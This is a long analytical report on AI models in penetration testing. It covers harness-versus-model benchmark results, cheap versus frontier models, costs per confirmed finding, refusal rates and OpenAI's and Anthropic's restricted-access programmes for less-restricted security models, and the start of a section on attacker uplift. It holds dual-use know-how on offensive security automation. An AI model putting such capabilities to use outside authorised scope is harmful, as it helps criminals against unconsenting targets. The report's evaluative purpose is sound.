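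The combination's result is impressive, but GPT-5.5 was already a strong model. In AISI's much plainer harness, it had finished the simulated network The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It might have completed some of Cato's scenarios with little help. Cato researcher Guy Weisel thinks other models would do about as well in the company's harness, but the published results cover only OpenAI models.

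In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) tested nine models with NeuroSploit, an open-source harness for penetration testing, on GOAD, the public practice network. The main measure was how many of 14 kinds of planted weakness an agent could find and prove. With the harness, all nine models covered between 96% and 100% of them. Three versions of Claude Opus also attempted the network without the harness, using the same security tools, account and description of the network.

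| Model | Coverage without the harness | Coverage with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 96% |

The weakest of the three models did far better with the harness than the strongest did without it. Higher token use does not explain the difference, because Opus 4.8 used nearly twice as many tokens without the harness. The gap also seems too large to be due to chance. This is the clearest evidence so far that a purpose-built tool can more than make up for using a weaker model.

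The effect may well be smaller elsewhere. Dos Santos wrote the NeuroSploit harness, which contains written instructions for 22 kinds of Active Directory work and plans for seven complete attacks. These cover the kinds of weakness that GOAD's makers deliberately included and documented. Supplying expert knowledge is a legitimate job for a harness, but here that knowledge closely matches the test. A real company might have a forgotten permission that none of the plans cover.

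A second measure favours the harness even more. Dos Santos counted how many stages of the harness's own seven plans each agent completed. Opus 4.8 scored 25% without the harness and 100% with it. The coverage figures are fairer, because the unassisted agent did not have those plans and could have scored badly even if it had taken over the network by another route.

The number of runs without the harness is also unclear. The description of the method gives three runs per model in each condition, which makes nine without the harness, but the analysis of failures counts 27. The harness has a different model check each finding, so a weak model's accuracy may partly reflect help from a stronger one.

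Inside the harness, the nine models scored within four percentage points of one another, and Dos Santos concludes from this that the harness matters more than the model. But every model scored at least 96%, and nearly all reached the top of the scale, so the test cannot show which would do best on a harder one. The models did differ in speed. GPT-6 Astra took over all three parts of the network in 118 minutes, while Opus 4.6 needed 182.

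Dos Santos tested GPT-6 Astra only with the harness, although it is also the model the comparison most needed to test without one. It might have done much better than Opus 4.8 when both ran without NeuroSploit, since it solved AISI's Zero Energy range with a plain agent program. The experiment shows that Opus 4.6 with a harness can beat Opus 4.8 without one, but not that it can match the best model available.

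Earlier evidence suggests that a harness can close only a limited gap between models. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the best of five older harnesses with GPT-4o did slightly worse than the worst one with GPT-5. GPT-4o and GPT-5 came out more than a year apart, while Opus 4.6 and 4.8 came out within months of each other. The models in Sola's tests were also close in strength, and GPT-5.5 with full context roughly matched Opus 4.8 with only the table descriptions. A harness may make up for several months of progress in models but not for a whole generation, although these tests differ too much to establish that.

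A weaker model in a good harness may match a frontier model without one, but a team with access to both could put the frontier model in the harness too. This would add little coverage on GOAD, where the weaker model had already found nearly everything, but the frontier model might again find more on a harder network.

### What happens with much cheaper models

Most of the models in the NeuroSploit study were large and recent, but teams that want to keep client data on their own machines often have to use smaller ones. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, McGrath's (2026) study for the testing firm TrustedSec, tested six self-hosted models on eight simple web-security tasks. Each model attempted each task 100 times, for a total of 4,800 runs. The worst model succeeded in 85.4% of its runs and the best, Google's Gemma 4, in 98.5%.

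McGrath deliberately kept the harness minimal, with one tool for sending web requests, one for encoding text, and no system for managing memory. The high scores therefore show how little software a small model needs for a simple job. But the practice application was well known, and McGrath's questions about it showed that all six models already had information about it.

The models did much worse on longer tasks. McGrath tested one of them on three tasks that involved extracting data over many steps, and it failed all 256 attempts. McGrath suspects that this was partly because the model lacked memory, which a better harness might fix. Nobody has tested that on these tasks, so the result shows only that this model could not do them with almost no help.

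A weak model can look level with a strong one if the test accepts an easier solution than its designer intended. On one task that McGrath later removed, the tools could not perform the intended attack, yet NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super passed 69 times. It reached the expected result by easier routes, and the program that marked the runs checked only the result. A similar problem affects one of the eight remaining tasks, where almost all the passes came from a shortcut.

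A more demanding test had less encouraging results. In *Agentic AI pentesting with Strix*, a tester ran 18 models in Strix, the open-source agent that Conde and colleagues also used. Each model normally had three runs against a private server with 14 vulnerabilities. The tester added up the severity scores of the vulnerabilities found, with a maximum possible total of 105.2. GLM 5.1, a predecessor of GLM-5.2, came first with an average of 61.1, and GPT-5.4 came second.

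Most of the cheap models had similar, mediocre scores, and the models that clearly did better all cost noticeably more. The tester found little sign of a model that was both cheap and good. Gemma 4, which had led McGrath's ranking, did poorly with Strix, and Nemotron 3 Super, which had passed 92% of McGrath's tasks, found nothing. So Strix's extra software was not enough to make these two models do well on a full test, even though they had done well on simple tasks. But the tester did not run the models without Strix, so Strix may have helped them all and still left the cheap ones behind.

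Files of written skills might help weak models more. *The Agent Is Not the Scanner* describes a test with a proper control. Its author gave 11 models 20 pieces of code and asked them to identify the vulnerabilities, three times with skills and three times without. The score was F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real flaws a model finds, called recall (R), with the share of its reports that are correct, called precision (P):

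F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The four weakest models gained an average of 0.066 from the skills, and the three strongest lost 0.038. Across all 11, models with lower starting scores tended to improve more (correlation −0.81). According to the author, weak models benefit from a list of what to look for and how to answer, while strong models already know this and lose some attention to the extra text.

That explanation is reasonable, but −0.81 overstates how well the pattern is established. The "11 models" are really six, because the author counted GPT-5.4 nano at four reasoning settings and GPT-5.4 mini at three. Luck also tends to create a negative correlation in a test like this. A model that happens to do badly in its first set of runs will probably do better in its second, even if the skills are useless. If the models truly differ by τ and luck adds σ to each score (both measured as standard deviations),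 the expected correlation with useless skills is

−σ / √(2(τ² + σ²))

If luck is half as large as the true differences between the models, this comes to about −0.32. Even if the models were all equally good, it would be only −0.71. So luck may have strengthened the pattern but probably did not create all of it.

The skills narrowed the gap but did not close it. The model that gained most, a small version of GPT-5.1 built for coding, rose from 0.48 to 0.59, while the best model scored 0.84 without skills. The paper's practical advice, to give full instructions to weak models and very few to strong ones, still makes sense. But the test used short pieces of code with nothing to run, so it does not show whether skills help on a live network.

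More recent cheap models may need less help. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) ranks models on 100 private web-security exercises. An exercise counts as solved only if the agent proves every stage of the attack. In late November, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of DeepSeek's smaller models, solved 21, a difference that luck could easily reverse. BB Arena sells similar exercises for training AI models, but it has no obvious reason to favour a cheap one. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 12, so on these exercises a team might have gained more by choosing the right cheap model than by paying for a better-known expensive one.

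### Finding a flaw in code is a different test

Some of the best-known evidence for cheap models comes from code review, in which the model reads a program and looks for flaws. A large program may have thousands of functions and only one serious flaw. Much of the work is deciding where to look, so giving a model the right piece of code does part of the job for it.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), the security company AISLE tested eight models on two flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found in operating systems. All eight identified the first flaw, but only one fully recovered the second, and one more earned partial credit. Critics of Anthropic cited the result as evidence that Mythos was nothing special.

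But AISLE had selected the relevant code and given the models hints about what might be wrong with it. The models also only had to describe how an attack might work, not build one. Semgrep, the company behind the code scanner that Cloudflare tried, ran a test with fewer hints. It gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the right files in Claude Code and asked them to find vulnerabilities. No model found either flaw in any trial. Most attempts failed even when Semgrep pointed to the right function.

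A model can also look good on preselected code because it raises false alarms. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions is flawed, and a model reports that flaw but also wrongly reports flaws in 5% of the safe functions. If a researcher shows the model only the flawed function, the result looks like a complete success. If the model has to check the whole program, it also produces about 500 false reports. A fair test therefore needs to include safe code, preferably with a corrected version of the flawed function.

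Narrowing the search is fair if the harness does it without being given the answer. In a later test, AISLE used software to select the code and rediscovered the easier flaw with cheap models, including GPT-5.4 nano. This is better evidence for AISLE's argument, but the company did not claim to have found the harder flaw this way. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a reason to emphasise what the surrounding software can do.

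Hacktron, which also sells code scanning, used two flaws that its own scanner had not found. A researcher at the company had discovered them in a widely used login program by guiding Claude Code through the source. Hacktron's pipeline then analysed the program, gathered its documentation and passed selected material to eight models. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Runs that found flaw A | Runs that found flaw B | Reports per run (approx.) |
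|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 260 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 390 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 264 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 490 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 180 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of the cheapest models, did as well as Opus. Hacktron suspects that its prompts happen to suit Flash Lite because its engineers used the model heavily during development. If so, the company's harness fits Flash Lite much as Include Security's script fitted Opus. This is still a success for the harness, but it may not carry over to other cheap models, since Haiku and nano did much worse with the same pipeline.

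Hacktron did not run the models without the pipeline, so it is unknown how much the pipeline contributed. It did compare what a model received in a successful run and a failed one. In the successful run, the pipeline had supplied a description of how companies deploy the program, without which flaw A looks harmless. This context plausibly explains the different results, but the comparison covers only two prompts.

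The figures also measure only whether each real flaw appeared somewhere in the output. A run with Flash Lite produced about 264 reports, which Hacktron had not yet validated. The company found that large models were more accurate at validating complex flaws, so a team might save money by searching with a weaker model but still need a strong one to check the results.

In *To the Frontier and Back Again*, McIntosh (2026), a researcher at the security company Umbriel, describes trying the same idea on Windows. With some human help, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code found a previously unknown flaw in 76 minutes, about an hour of which went on setting up the environment. McIntosh then repeated the search with open-weight models. GLM found the flaw unaided, and most of the others found it with a little guidance. Most also produced a working demonstration.

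GLM's result is strong evidence that an open-weight model can do this kind of work in a good environment. The results with a nudge are harder to interpret, because by then McIntosh knew where the flaw was. McIntosh's own caution shows how much a hint can help. While one of the project's two flaws remained unpatched, McIntosh withheld even the name of the affected Windows service, reasoning that other people could use AI to find the flaw from it.

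Booz Allen's flaw-finding test may point to a wider gap between models. The firm says that models of every kind did well on a flaw it had planted in a small program, while nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine flaw in a large library. But its account is confused. In the same paragraph, the firm also credits Anthropic's frontier models with finding the genuine flaw, as The Next Web pointed out. And eight of the 18 models scored 0 on the half of the index that includes the planted flaw, which is hard to reconcile with models of every kind doing well on it. Still, the general pattern matches AISLE's and Semgrep's results, with weaker models coming closest to stronger ones when the flaw is simple and somebody has already narrowed the search.

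### What repeated runs can make up for

Hacktron's case for small models depends on running them many times. For the price of one run with Opus, the company could run GPT-5.4 nano 28 times. If a model succeeds with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 20% chance of success per run has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

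Hacktron applies the formula to nano, which found flaw A once in ten runs, and calculates that 20 runs would find it almost 90% of the time. That is correct if nano's true rate is 10%, but one success in ten runs is too little data to estimate the rate reliably. A model with a true rate of 2% would find the flaw at least once in ten runs about 18% of the time. At that rate, 20 more runs would find it only a third of the time.

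Someone also has to recognise the successful run. This is easy when an agent has to take control of a practice machine, because a program can check whether it did, but harder when the agent produces a list of possible flaws. Suppose a model with a 20% success rate makes ten runs, and each of the eight failures produces a convincing false report. If the validator wrongly accepts a quarter of these, the team is left on average with two real findings and two false ones. Twenty runs of nano in Hacktron's pipeline would produce about 1,560 reports before anyone removed the duplicates, compared with about 260 from one run of Opus. A weak validator could cancel much of the cheap model's benefit.

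An average success rate can also be misleading. A model might succeed in 20% of its runs across ten targets. If it has a 20% chance on each target, ten runs per target should solve about nine of them. But if it always solves two targets and never solves the other eight, it will still have solved only two after a thousand runs. Readers can tell these cases apart only if researchers report the results of repeated runs for each target.

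Repetition is also riskier on a client's network than in a laboratory. Dos Santos restored GOAD to its original state after every run, but a client cannot reset a network that its business is using. If each attempt had a 5% chance of interrupting an important service, ten attempts would have about a 40% chance of causing at least one interruption. Repeated runs are much safer for code review, or for identity assessment on a copy of the permissions, because the agent only reads.

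Running a model more times doesn't help if it has no chance of success, as was probably true of McGrath's model on data extraction. If a harness can supply what the model lacks, even a small improvement could be valuable. If the harness raised the chance of success from zero to 5%, 45 independent runs would have a 90% chance of at least one success.

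## How do security teams decide when they need a frontier model?

A team cannot always use the most capable model. The client may not allow its data to leave the testers' machines, the model may refuse the work, or its maker may deny the team access. Practitioners who have described how they choose a model treat these obstacles as seriously as capability and price. Their advice comes from experience, not controlled tests, and most of them work for companies that sell models or testing.

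### Matching the model to the work

Much of a security test needs no language model. *The Evolution of AI-Powered Security Consultants* (2026), by a consultant at the testing firm IOActive, recommends ordinary code for jobs such as converting files or checking a program's components against a list of known flaws, because code is faster, cheaper and more predictable. The firm uses a model for questions of judgement, such as whether a combination of settings that looks safe creates a weakness in context. In one test of a device's built-in software, conventional tools mapped the functions and a model analysed the results overnight. The model found that the recovery mode could load an update without checking that it was genuine. The flaw spanned several functions, none of which looked wrong alone.

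IOActive also argues that the largest model is rarely the best for a particular kind of analysis, because a much smaller one with extra training on the relevant vulnerabilities will beat it. The firm gives no measurements and published its argument in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Cheaper models have had mixed results in published tests, so a team should try one on its own work before relying on it.

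A stronger model can make a large difference on very hard problems. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps said GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security model OpenAI released in August 2026, took no more than a day to solve problems that earlier models had worked on for weeks, on and off, without success. This is one customer's remark in OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), so it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

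Security teams can start with a cheaper model and move to a stronger one when it gets stuck. This suits tasks with a clear finish, such as taking over a practice machine, because the team can see when the model has failed. Failure is harder to detect when the task is to search a program for unknown flaws, since a weak model that misses everything produces the same empty report as a strong model that has searched safe code. Teams therefore have more reason to begin with the strongest model available when they need an open-ended search of something important.

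Clint Gibler, OpenAI's cyber lead, suggested dividing the work by stage instead. In a Black Hat conference panel recorded in CyberWire's *Frontier models and the future of cyber defense* (2026), he advised using one of OpenAI's general-purpose models to look for possible weaknesses. A team could then switch to a more cyber-focused model if it needs to prove a weakness is exploitable. This would help a company decide what to fix first when its scanners have reported 10,000 possible vulnerabilities.

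OpenAI sells both kinds of model, but its own tests partly support the advice. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber, the security model, at finding flaws in a code repository and writing them up. OpenAI thinks this is because the security model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. At turning known flaws into working attacks, the security model scored higher on one test, while Sol scored higher on a harder one in which each model had 300 turns. The security model is therefore not clearly better at proving that a flaw is exploitable, and a major reason to use it is that the general model often refuses the work.

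SpecterOps (2026) joined OpenAI's trusted-access programme in April to learn which attack paths a frontier model would identify or exploit, since attackers may use similar models. A cheaper model could be good enough to assess a client's permissions without showing which paths a frontier model would find.

The need for repeatable results does not favour either kind of model. A bank that commissions the same test every year wants any change in the results to reflect a change in its security, but even strong models vary from run to run. IOActive addresses this by limiting the model to a narrow task within a pipeline of ordinary code. According to Ciccone's *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* (2026), XBOW, which sells automated penetration tests, uses fixed checks to confirm most findings. These measures make the checking repeatable, but the search can still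 miss a flaw one year that it found the year before.

### What a confirmed finding costs

Specialized security models vary widely in price. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, released in November 2026, costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6-Cyber*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But the price per token is a poor guide to the price of a result, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task and someone has to check the results.

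A simple formula includes the checking:

cost per confirmed finding = (run cost + review cost) ÷ chance of success

If each run succeeds with probability p, a team needs 1/p runs on average for one success, and it pays for each run and its review. The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| | Stronger model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a run | $40 | $4 |
| Chance of success per run | 60% | 20% |
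| Cost per finding with a $50 review | $150 | $270 |
| Cost per finding with a $5 review | $75 | $45 |

If reviewing each run takes $50 of a person's time, the stronger model costs less per finding, even though each of its runs costs ten times as much. The weaker model needs five runs per finding, so the team pays for five reviews. If a validator cuts the cost of a review to $5, the weaker model becomes cheaper. The two models cost the same when a review costs $14.

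The formula assumes that runs are independent, every run needs a review, reviews are always right and all findings are equally valuable. Runs are often not independent, because a model may always find some flaws and never find others, however many runs the team pays for.

The validator may also make mistakes. Suppose every failed run produces a convincing false report, the validator passes a quarter of them, and a person spends $50 dismissing each one that gets through. The weaker model fails four times for every success, so one false report gets through per success and the cost rises from $45 to $95. The stronger model fails twice for every three successes, so its cost rises from $75 to about $83, making it the cheaper choice again. A team should therefore measure its validator's error rate before switching to a weaker model to save money.

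A validator also costs money to build. If building one cost $20,000 and reduced the cost of the best option from $150 to $45 per finding, the team would save $105 per finding and need about 190 findings to recover the cost. A consultancy that tests many clients might reach that number in months, whereas a company that tests one network a year might never reach it.

Time can matter more than either cost. To have at least a 95% chance of finding a particular flaw, the team would need four runs of the stronger model or 14 of the cheaper one. The extra runs add little time if the team can do them in parallel on copies of the code, but they could use up a two-week test on a live network, where each run may also disrupt something.

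Some organisations will pay less than the full price. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. If a subsidy made the stronger model's runs free, that model would be the cheaper choice in the example whether a review cost $50 or $5.

### When the client's data cannot leave

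Clients have started asking IOActive on the first call of an engagement whether its AI tools send their information to outside infrastructure. One client's security chief told the firm that any data leaving the engagement would breach their non-disclosure agreement. Unless the client grants an exception, that rule excludes any model that runs only on its maker's servers, however good the model is. IOActive therefore runs open-weight models on local machines.

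The firm admits that such clients are somewhat inconsistent, because their own developers have probably already shared much of the same code with online AI assistants. But the findings of a security test are more sensitive than the code, because they describe how to break the software. In an identity assessment, the permission graph is sensitive even before the testers have analysed it.

A supplier's promise not to store data may satisfy some clients, but access to a security model doesn't automatically include one. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, customers must arrange zero data retention separately and should confirm that it covers their project before they start. For GPT-6 Cyber, projects with zero data retention generally also have to use a system called Private Safety Processing. Model makers most want to monitor the use of the models that refuse least, which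 can conflict with a client's wish that nobody else see the data.

Some highly sensitive organisations can use frontier models on infrastructure they already trust. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that approved US public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for government work. This includes use with data covered by ITAR, the US rules on exporting defence technology. This access does not help a private client whose contract forbids any outside processing.

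### Refusals and OpenAI's access programme

Many defenders have found that frontier models often refuse their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A model often cannot tell an authorised test from a crime, because the two may involve identical actions and differ only in whether the target's owner agreed. Robby Winchester, SpecterOps' chief services officer, pointed out at Black Hat that his testers would be committing a crime if they did the same work a week after the agreement ended.

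OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to advanced security requests, such as ones about getting round a login or gaining higher privileges:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue is the lower tier of OpenAI's trusted-access programme. It removes filters that screen requests to Sol, but Sol itself is still trained to refuse. The test measures whether a model responds, not whether its answer works, and it contains only the kinds of request a general model is most likely to refuse. So it doesn't show that Sol is unhelpful for defensive work such as code review, where Blue may make much more difference. But for a team that has to carry out attacks, the gap between 2% and 95% matters more than any plausible difference in skill.

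OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and announced further tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. On 16 April it named a first group of organisations, including SpecterOps, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. The current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from 10 August, and GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Staying within scope depends on the model's behaviour, so this claim needs the same caution as any other limit of that kind.

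At the end of November 2026, the main routes to models with fewer refusals were these:

| Access | Who can apply | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | GPT-6 Cyber |
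| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Organisations | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

OpenAI says an individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. An organisation must pass a business check and, for Red, also enforce single sign-on. To use GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation must by default restrict access through OpenAI's API to approved network addresses. OpenAI may still turn down a team that meets every condition, and it warns that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access.

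These rules limit independent testers and consultancies, which do much of the world's penetration testing. An independent tester cannot apply for Red as an individual and can use only Blue, under which Sol completed 2% of the advanced requests. A consultancy can apply as an organisation, but OpenAI restricts ordinary Daybreak access to a team's internal work and excludes "externally offered security services." An in-house team can therefore use Red to test its own company's network, but a consultancy needs to become a partner to run the same test for a client.

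OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says that partners may use the models in work for customers, with safeguards such as a defined scope and logging, but may not give customers access. SpecterOps joined as a partner on 5 November and can now use Daybreak Red in its work for clients. For a client that would not qualify for access itself, hiring a partner may be the only way to benefit from these models.

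### Anthropic's programme and the June withdrawal

Anthropic was stricter at first. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos Preview and later Mythos 5. On 21 August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in its own security product, Claude Security, promised it for partners' tools and set out plans to expand the Cyber Verification Program (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). By November, Anthropic was describing Glasswing as its earlier limited-access programme, and security teams now apply for access through the verification programme instead. Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security.

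Some organisations in the earlier programme reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities in total between April and July. Booz Allen said one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight live systems across 138 repositories in 12 days, and that a larger team would otherwise have needed several months. Both reports suggest that access was valuable, but neither shows how much another model would have found with the same effort.

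A team refused access to Mythos may still have access to the model's underlying ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that Mythos and Fable, which anyone can use, are the same model with different safeguards. A team may have no reason to apply for Mythos if Fable will do the task, such as explaining a permission graph to a client.

Even teams with approval to use a model can lose access suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*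 analysed it, so customers could not read its terms.

The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted US organisations on Friday 26 June, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but penetration tests are often short. A two-week test that started on Monday 15 June and depended on Mythos 5 would have reached its last day before any organisation regained access.

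Using a second American supplier gives only partial protection, because one change of policy can affect several companies at once. DW reported that OpenAI, too, received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Suppliers also retire models routinely, which is slower but more certain. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and teams that built around it have to move before then.

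An open-weight model is the usual fallback, because nobody can switch off a copy that a team has on its own machines. The team has to buy or rent enough computing power to run it and accept any gaps in its abilities. The fallback is useful only if the team has already tested it in the same harness, since instructions and tools that suit one model may not suit another. A consultancy such as IOActive, which already runs local models for confidential work, gets this fallback at little extra cost. IOActive also designs its system so that the model is the easiest part to replace. But an open-weight model may have no safeguards, as Winchester noted at Black Hat, so the harness has to enforce all the limits on what it can attack.

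### What testing firms do now

CREST, a body that accredits security-testing firms, published research in November 2026 on threat-led penetration testing, a kind of red-team exercise based on intelligence about the attackers a particular organisation faces. Tests under the TIBER-EU scheme for banks are one example. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* that 26 providers answered CREST's survey and that CREST held two roundtables with security professionals and representatives of institutions. The research concentrated on financial services.

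Of the 26 providers, 81% (which would be 21) use AI beyond experimentation. Even if CREST had picked the firms at random, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 91%, given the sample size. Firms interested in AI may also have been more willing to answer.

The most common live use of AI is reporting and assessment, followed by reconnaissance and test preparation. A general model can do much of this without refusing, so wide use of AI does not mean that many teams need models such as GPT-6 Cyber. CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, an earlier survey of ordinary penetration tests, similarly found that 47% of organisations used AI for reporting and 44% for vulnerability scanning. But to draft a report, the model must read the findings, which a client may forbid testers to share externally.

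Few firms let AI run a test by itself. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered CREST's question about this allows it, while one commercial provider does. Eleven is a small sample, but the practice is probably uncommon among regulated providers. If a quarter of them allowed it, there would be only about a 4% chance that a random sample of 11 included none that did.

Confidentiality appears to matter as much to providers as control, since 68% of respondents placed each among their top three risks. Some 92% thought sending client information to an external AI service required the client's explicit approval, while 62% thought autonomous testing did. The gap is surprising, since an autonomous agent can damage a client's systems. Perhaps some respondents thought permission for a test already covers how the testers carry it out, though the percentages alone cannot confirm this.

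In red-team exercises, making an agent wait for human approval before each step may slow the simulated attack below the speed of a real one and give the defenders extra time. According to Pogorelec, CREST recommends recording such changes to the test conditions and considering how they affect the conclusions. CREST has an interest in firms worrying about control, since it now offers an assurance scheme for penetration testing that uses AI, but the concern is sound here because a bank that catches a slowed-down attack learns less about how it would handle a fast one.

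### Building a tool or buying one

Much of the published advice on whether to build an AI penetration-testing tool comes from companies that sell an alternative. Synack's *Considering Build vs. Buy for AI Pentesting?* argues that a frontier model by itself produces many false positives and shallow findings, and that a team can build a demonstration in a weekend but most of the work is in making it dependable. Synack sells an AI penetration-testing service, and its conclusion favours that service on nearly every point.

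Some of Synack's argument still holds. Tenable found raw model output too noisy to pass to people without a working demonstration, and Cloudflare needed about six weeks to turn its instructions into a harness. But Cloudflare's experience also weakens the argument, because it shows that a capable engineering team can build a useful tool fairly quickly. Cloudflare is unusually well equipped to do so, though, and its tool reads code instead of attacking live networks, where mistakes do more harm.

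Synack's argument about maintenance is stronger. Someone has to retest the whole system whenever a supplier retires a model or the team changes a tool, and small internal tools often fall out of use when the person who built them loses interest. Synack also warns that engineers who watch the token bill begin to run fewer tests. It recommends a fixed price instead, but the seller then keeps more of the fee by running fewer tests or using cheaper models, so buyers need to know how much testing the price includes.

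Synack also argues that most compliance frameworks require an independent third party, so a company with its own tool may still have to pay for an outside test. This is worth checking with an auditor, but Synack overstates it. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, the payment-card standard that Synack lists first, accepts a qualified internal tester who is organisationally independent.

Ciccone, writing for XBOW, uses a list of questions to argue for buying a tool. They include how a system determines what it has not yet tested, whether the same model proposes and validates a finding, and who will update the tool when models change. Many lead to a description of an XBOW feature, but a team could usefully ask them of any seller, including XBOW, or of its own engineers.

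Persistence is now a weaker reason to buy a security product, at least for teams with access to the newest models. In June 2026, Ciccone wrote that language models give up easily, and Include Security had seen Claude Code stop too early. By November, GPT-6 Astra worked for a median of almost 43 hours to solve AISI's Zero Energy range with a plain agent program. Ciccone's question about what a system has not yet tested remains more relevant.

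Access rules may push teams towards buying security products, whatever they think of these arguments. Axios reported that OpenAI lets companies including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its restricted models into their security products, so a customer may benefit from a model it could not obtain for itself. However, the vendor can still lose access to that model. A vendor that depended on Mythos 5 would have lost it on 12 June along with everyone else, so customers should ask vendors which model they would use as a replacement.

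## How much practical help do these systems give attackers?

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their security models because a model that helps a penetration tester can also help a criminal. Uplift, the help that AI adds, depends on what the criminal could already do without it. Scanners, libraries of ready-made attacks and markets in stolen passwords all existed before language models.

### Why a test score does not measure uplift

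A criminal who can already break into one small company a week might use AI to break into a better-defended company (a gain in skill), finish an ordinary break-in within a day (speed), attack twenty companies at once (scale) or do the same work for less money (cost). These gains overlap, since faster attacks usually cost less and cheaper ones let an attacker try more targets, but they threaten different victims. A bank with good security has most to fear from more skilful attackers, while a small firm with neglected systems may have been safe only because attacking it was not worth anyone's time.

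Most test scores don't measure these gains, because they record only what the AI achieves, not what the same attacker could have done without it. In Luo and colleagues' test, for example, Gemini 3 Pro gained control of 69% of the simpler servers with Metasploit's ready-made attacks available, but a person with some training and the same tool might have gained control of many of them. If that person could have managed 60%, the uplift in skill would be small, although Gemini might still have saved a lot of time.

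A model with a low score can also help an attacker a lot. Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, and a criminal succeeds at four of them 90% of the time and at the fifth only 10% of the time. The whole attack works in about 7% of attempts. A model that is useless at every step except the hard one, where it raises the chance of success to 30%, triples the criminal's overall success rate. A model that guarantees success at one of the easy steps raises the overall rate by only a ninth.

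AI companies' safety rules still mostly rely on measures of ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that its members' thresholds for cyber risk mainly depend on whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out a whole attack alone. Helping non-experts is a form of uplift, but acting alone is not necessarily one, because criminals might already have been able to carry out the same attack just as cheaply. Amazon's threshold does account for what attackers could already do, counting only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools." The Forum concedes that its members have not settled how much help is "significant" or how test results translate into risk.

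### A study that puts numbers on uplift

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps attackers would be a controlled trial in which all of them have the same conventional tools but only some have AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out that such trials are expensive, cannot realistically include state spies and cannot show how much future models would help, so they tried to estimate AI's effect from test scores and expert judgement instead. Most of the lead researchers work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks.

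They began with nine kinds of attack. They rated the attackers from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable state agencies).

| Attacker's level | Attack | Estimated effect of late-2025 AI on yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
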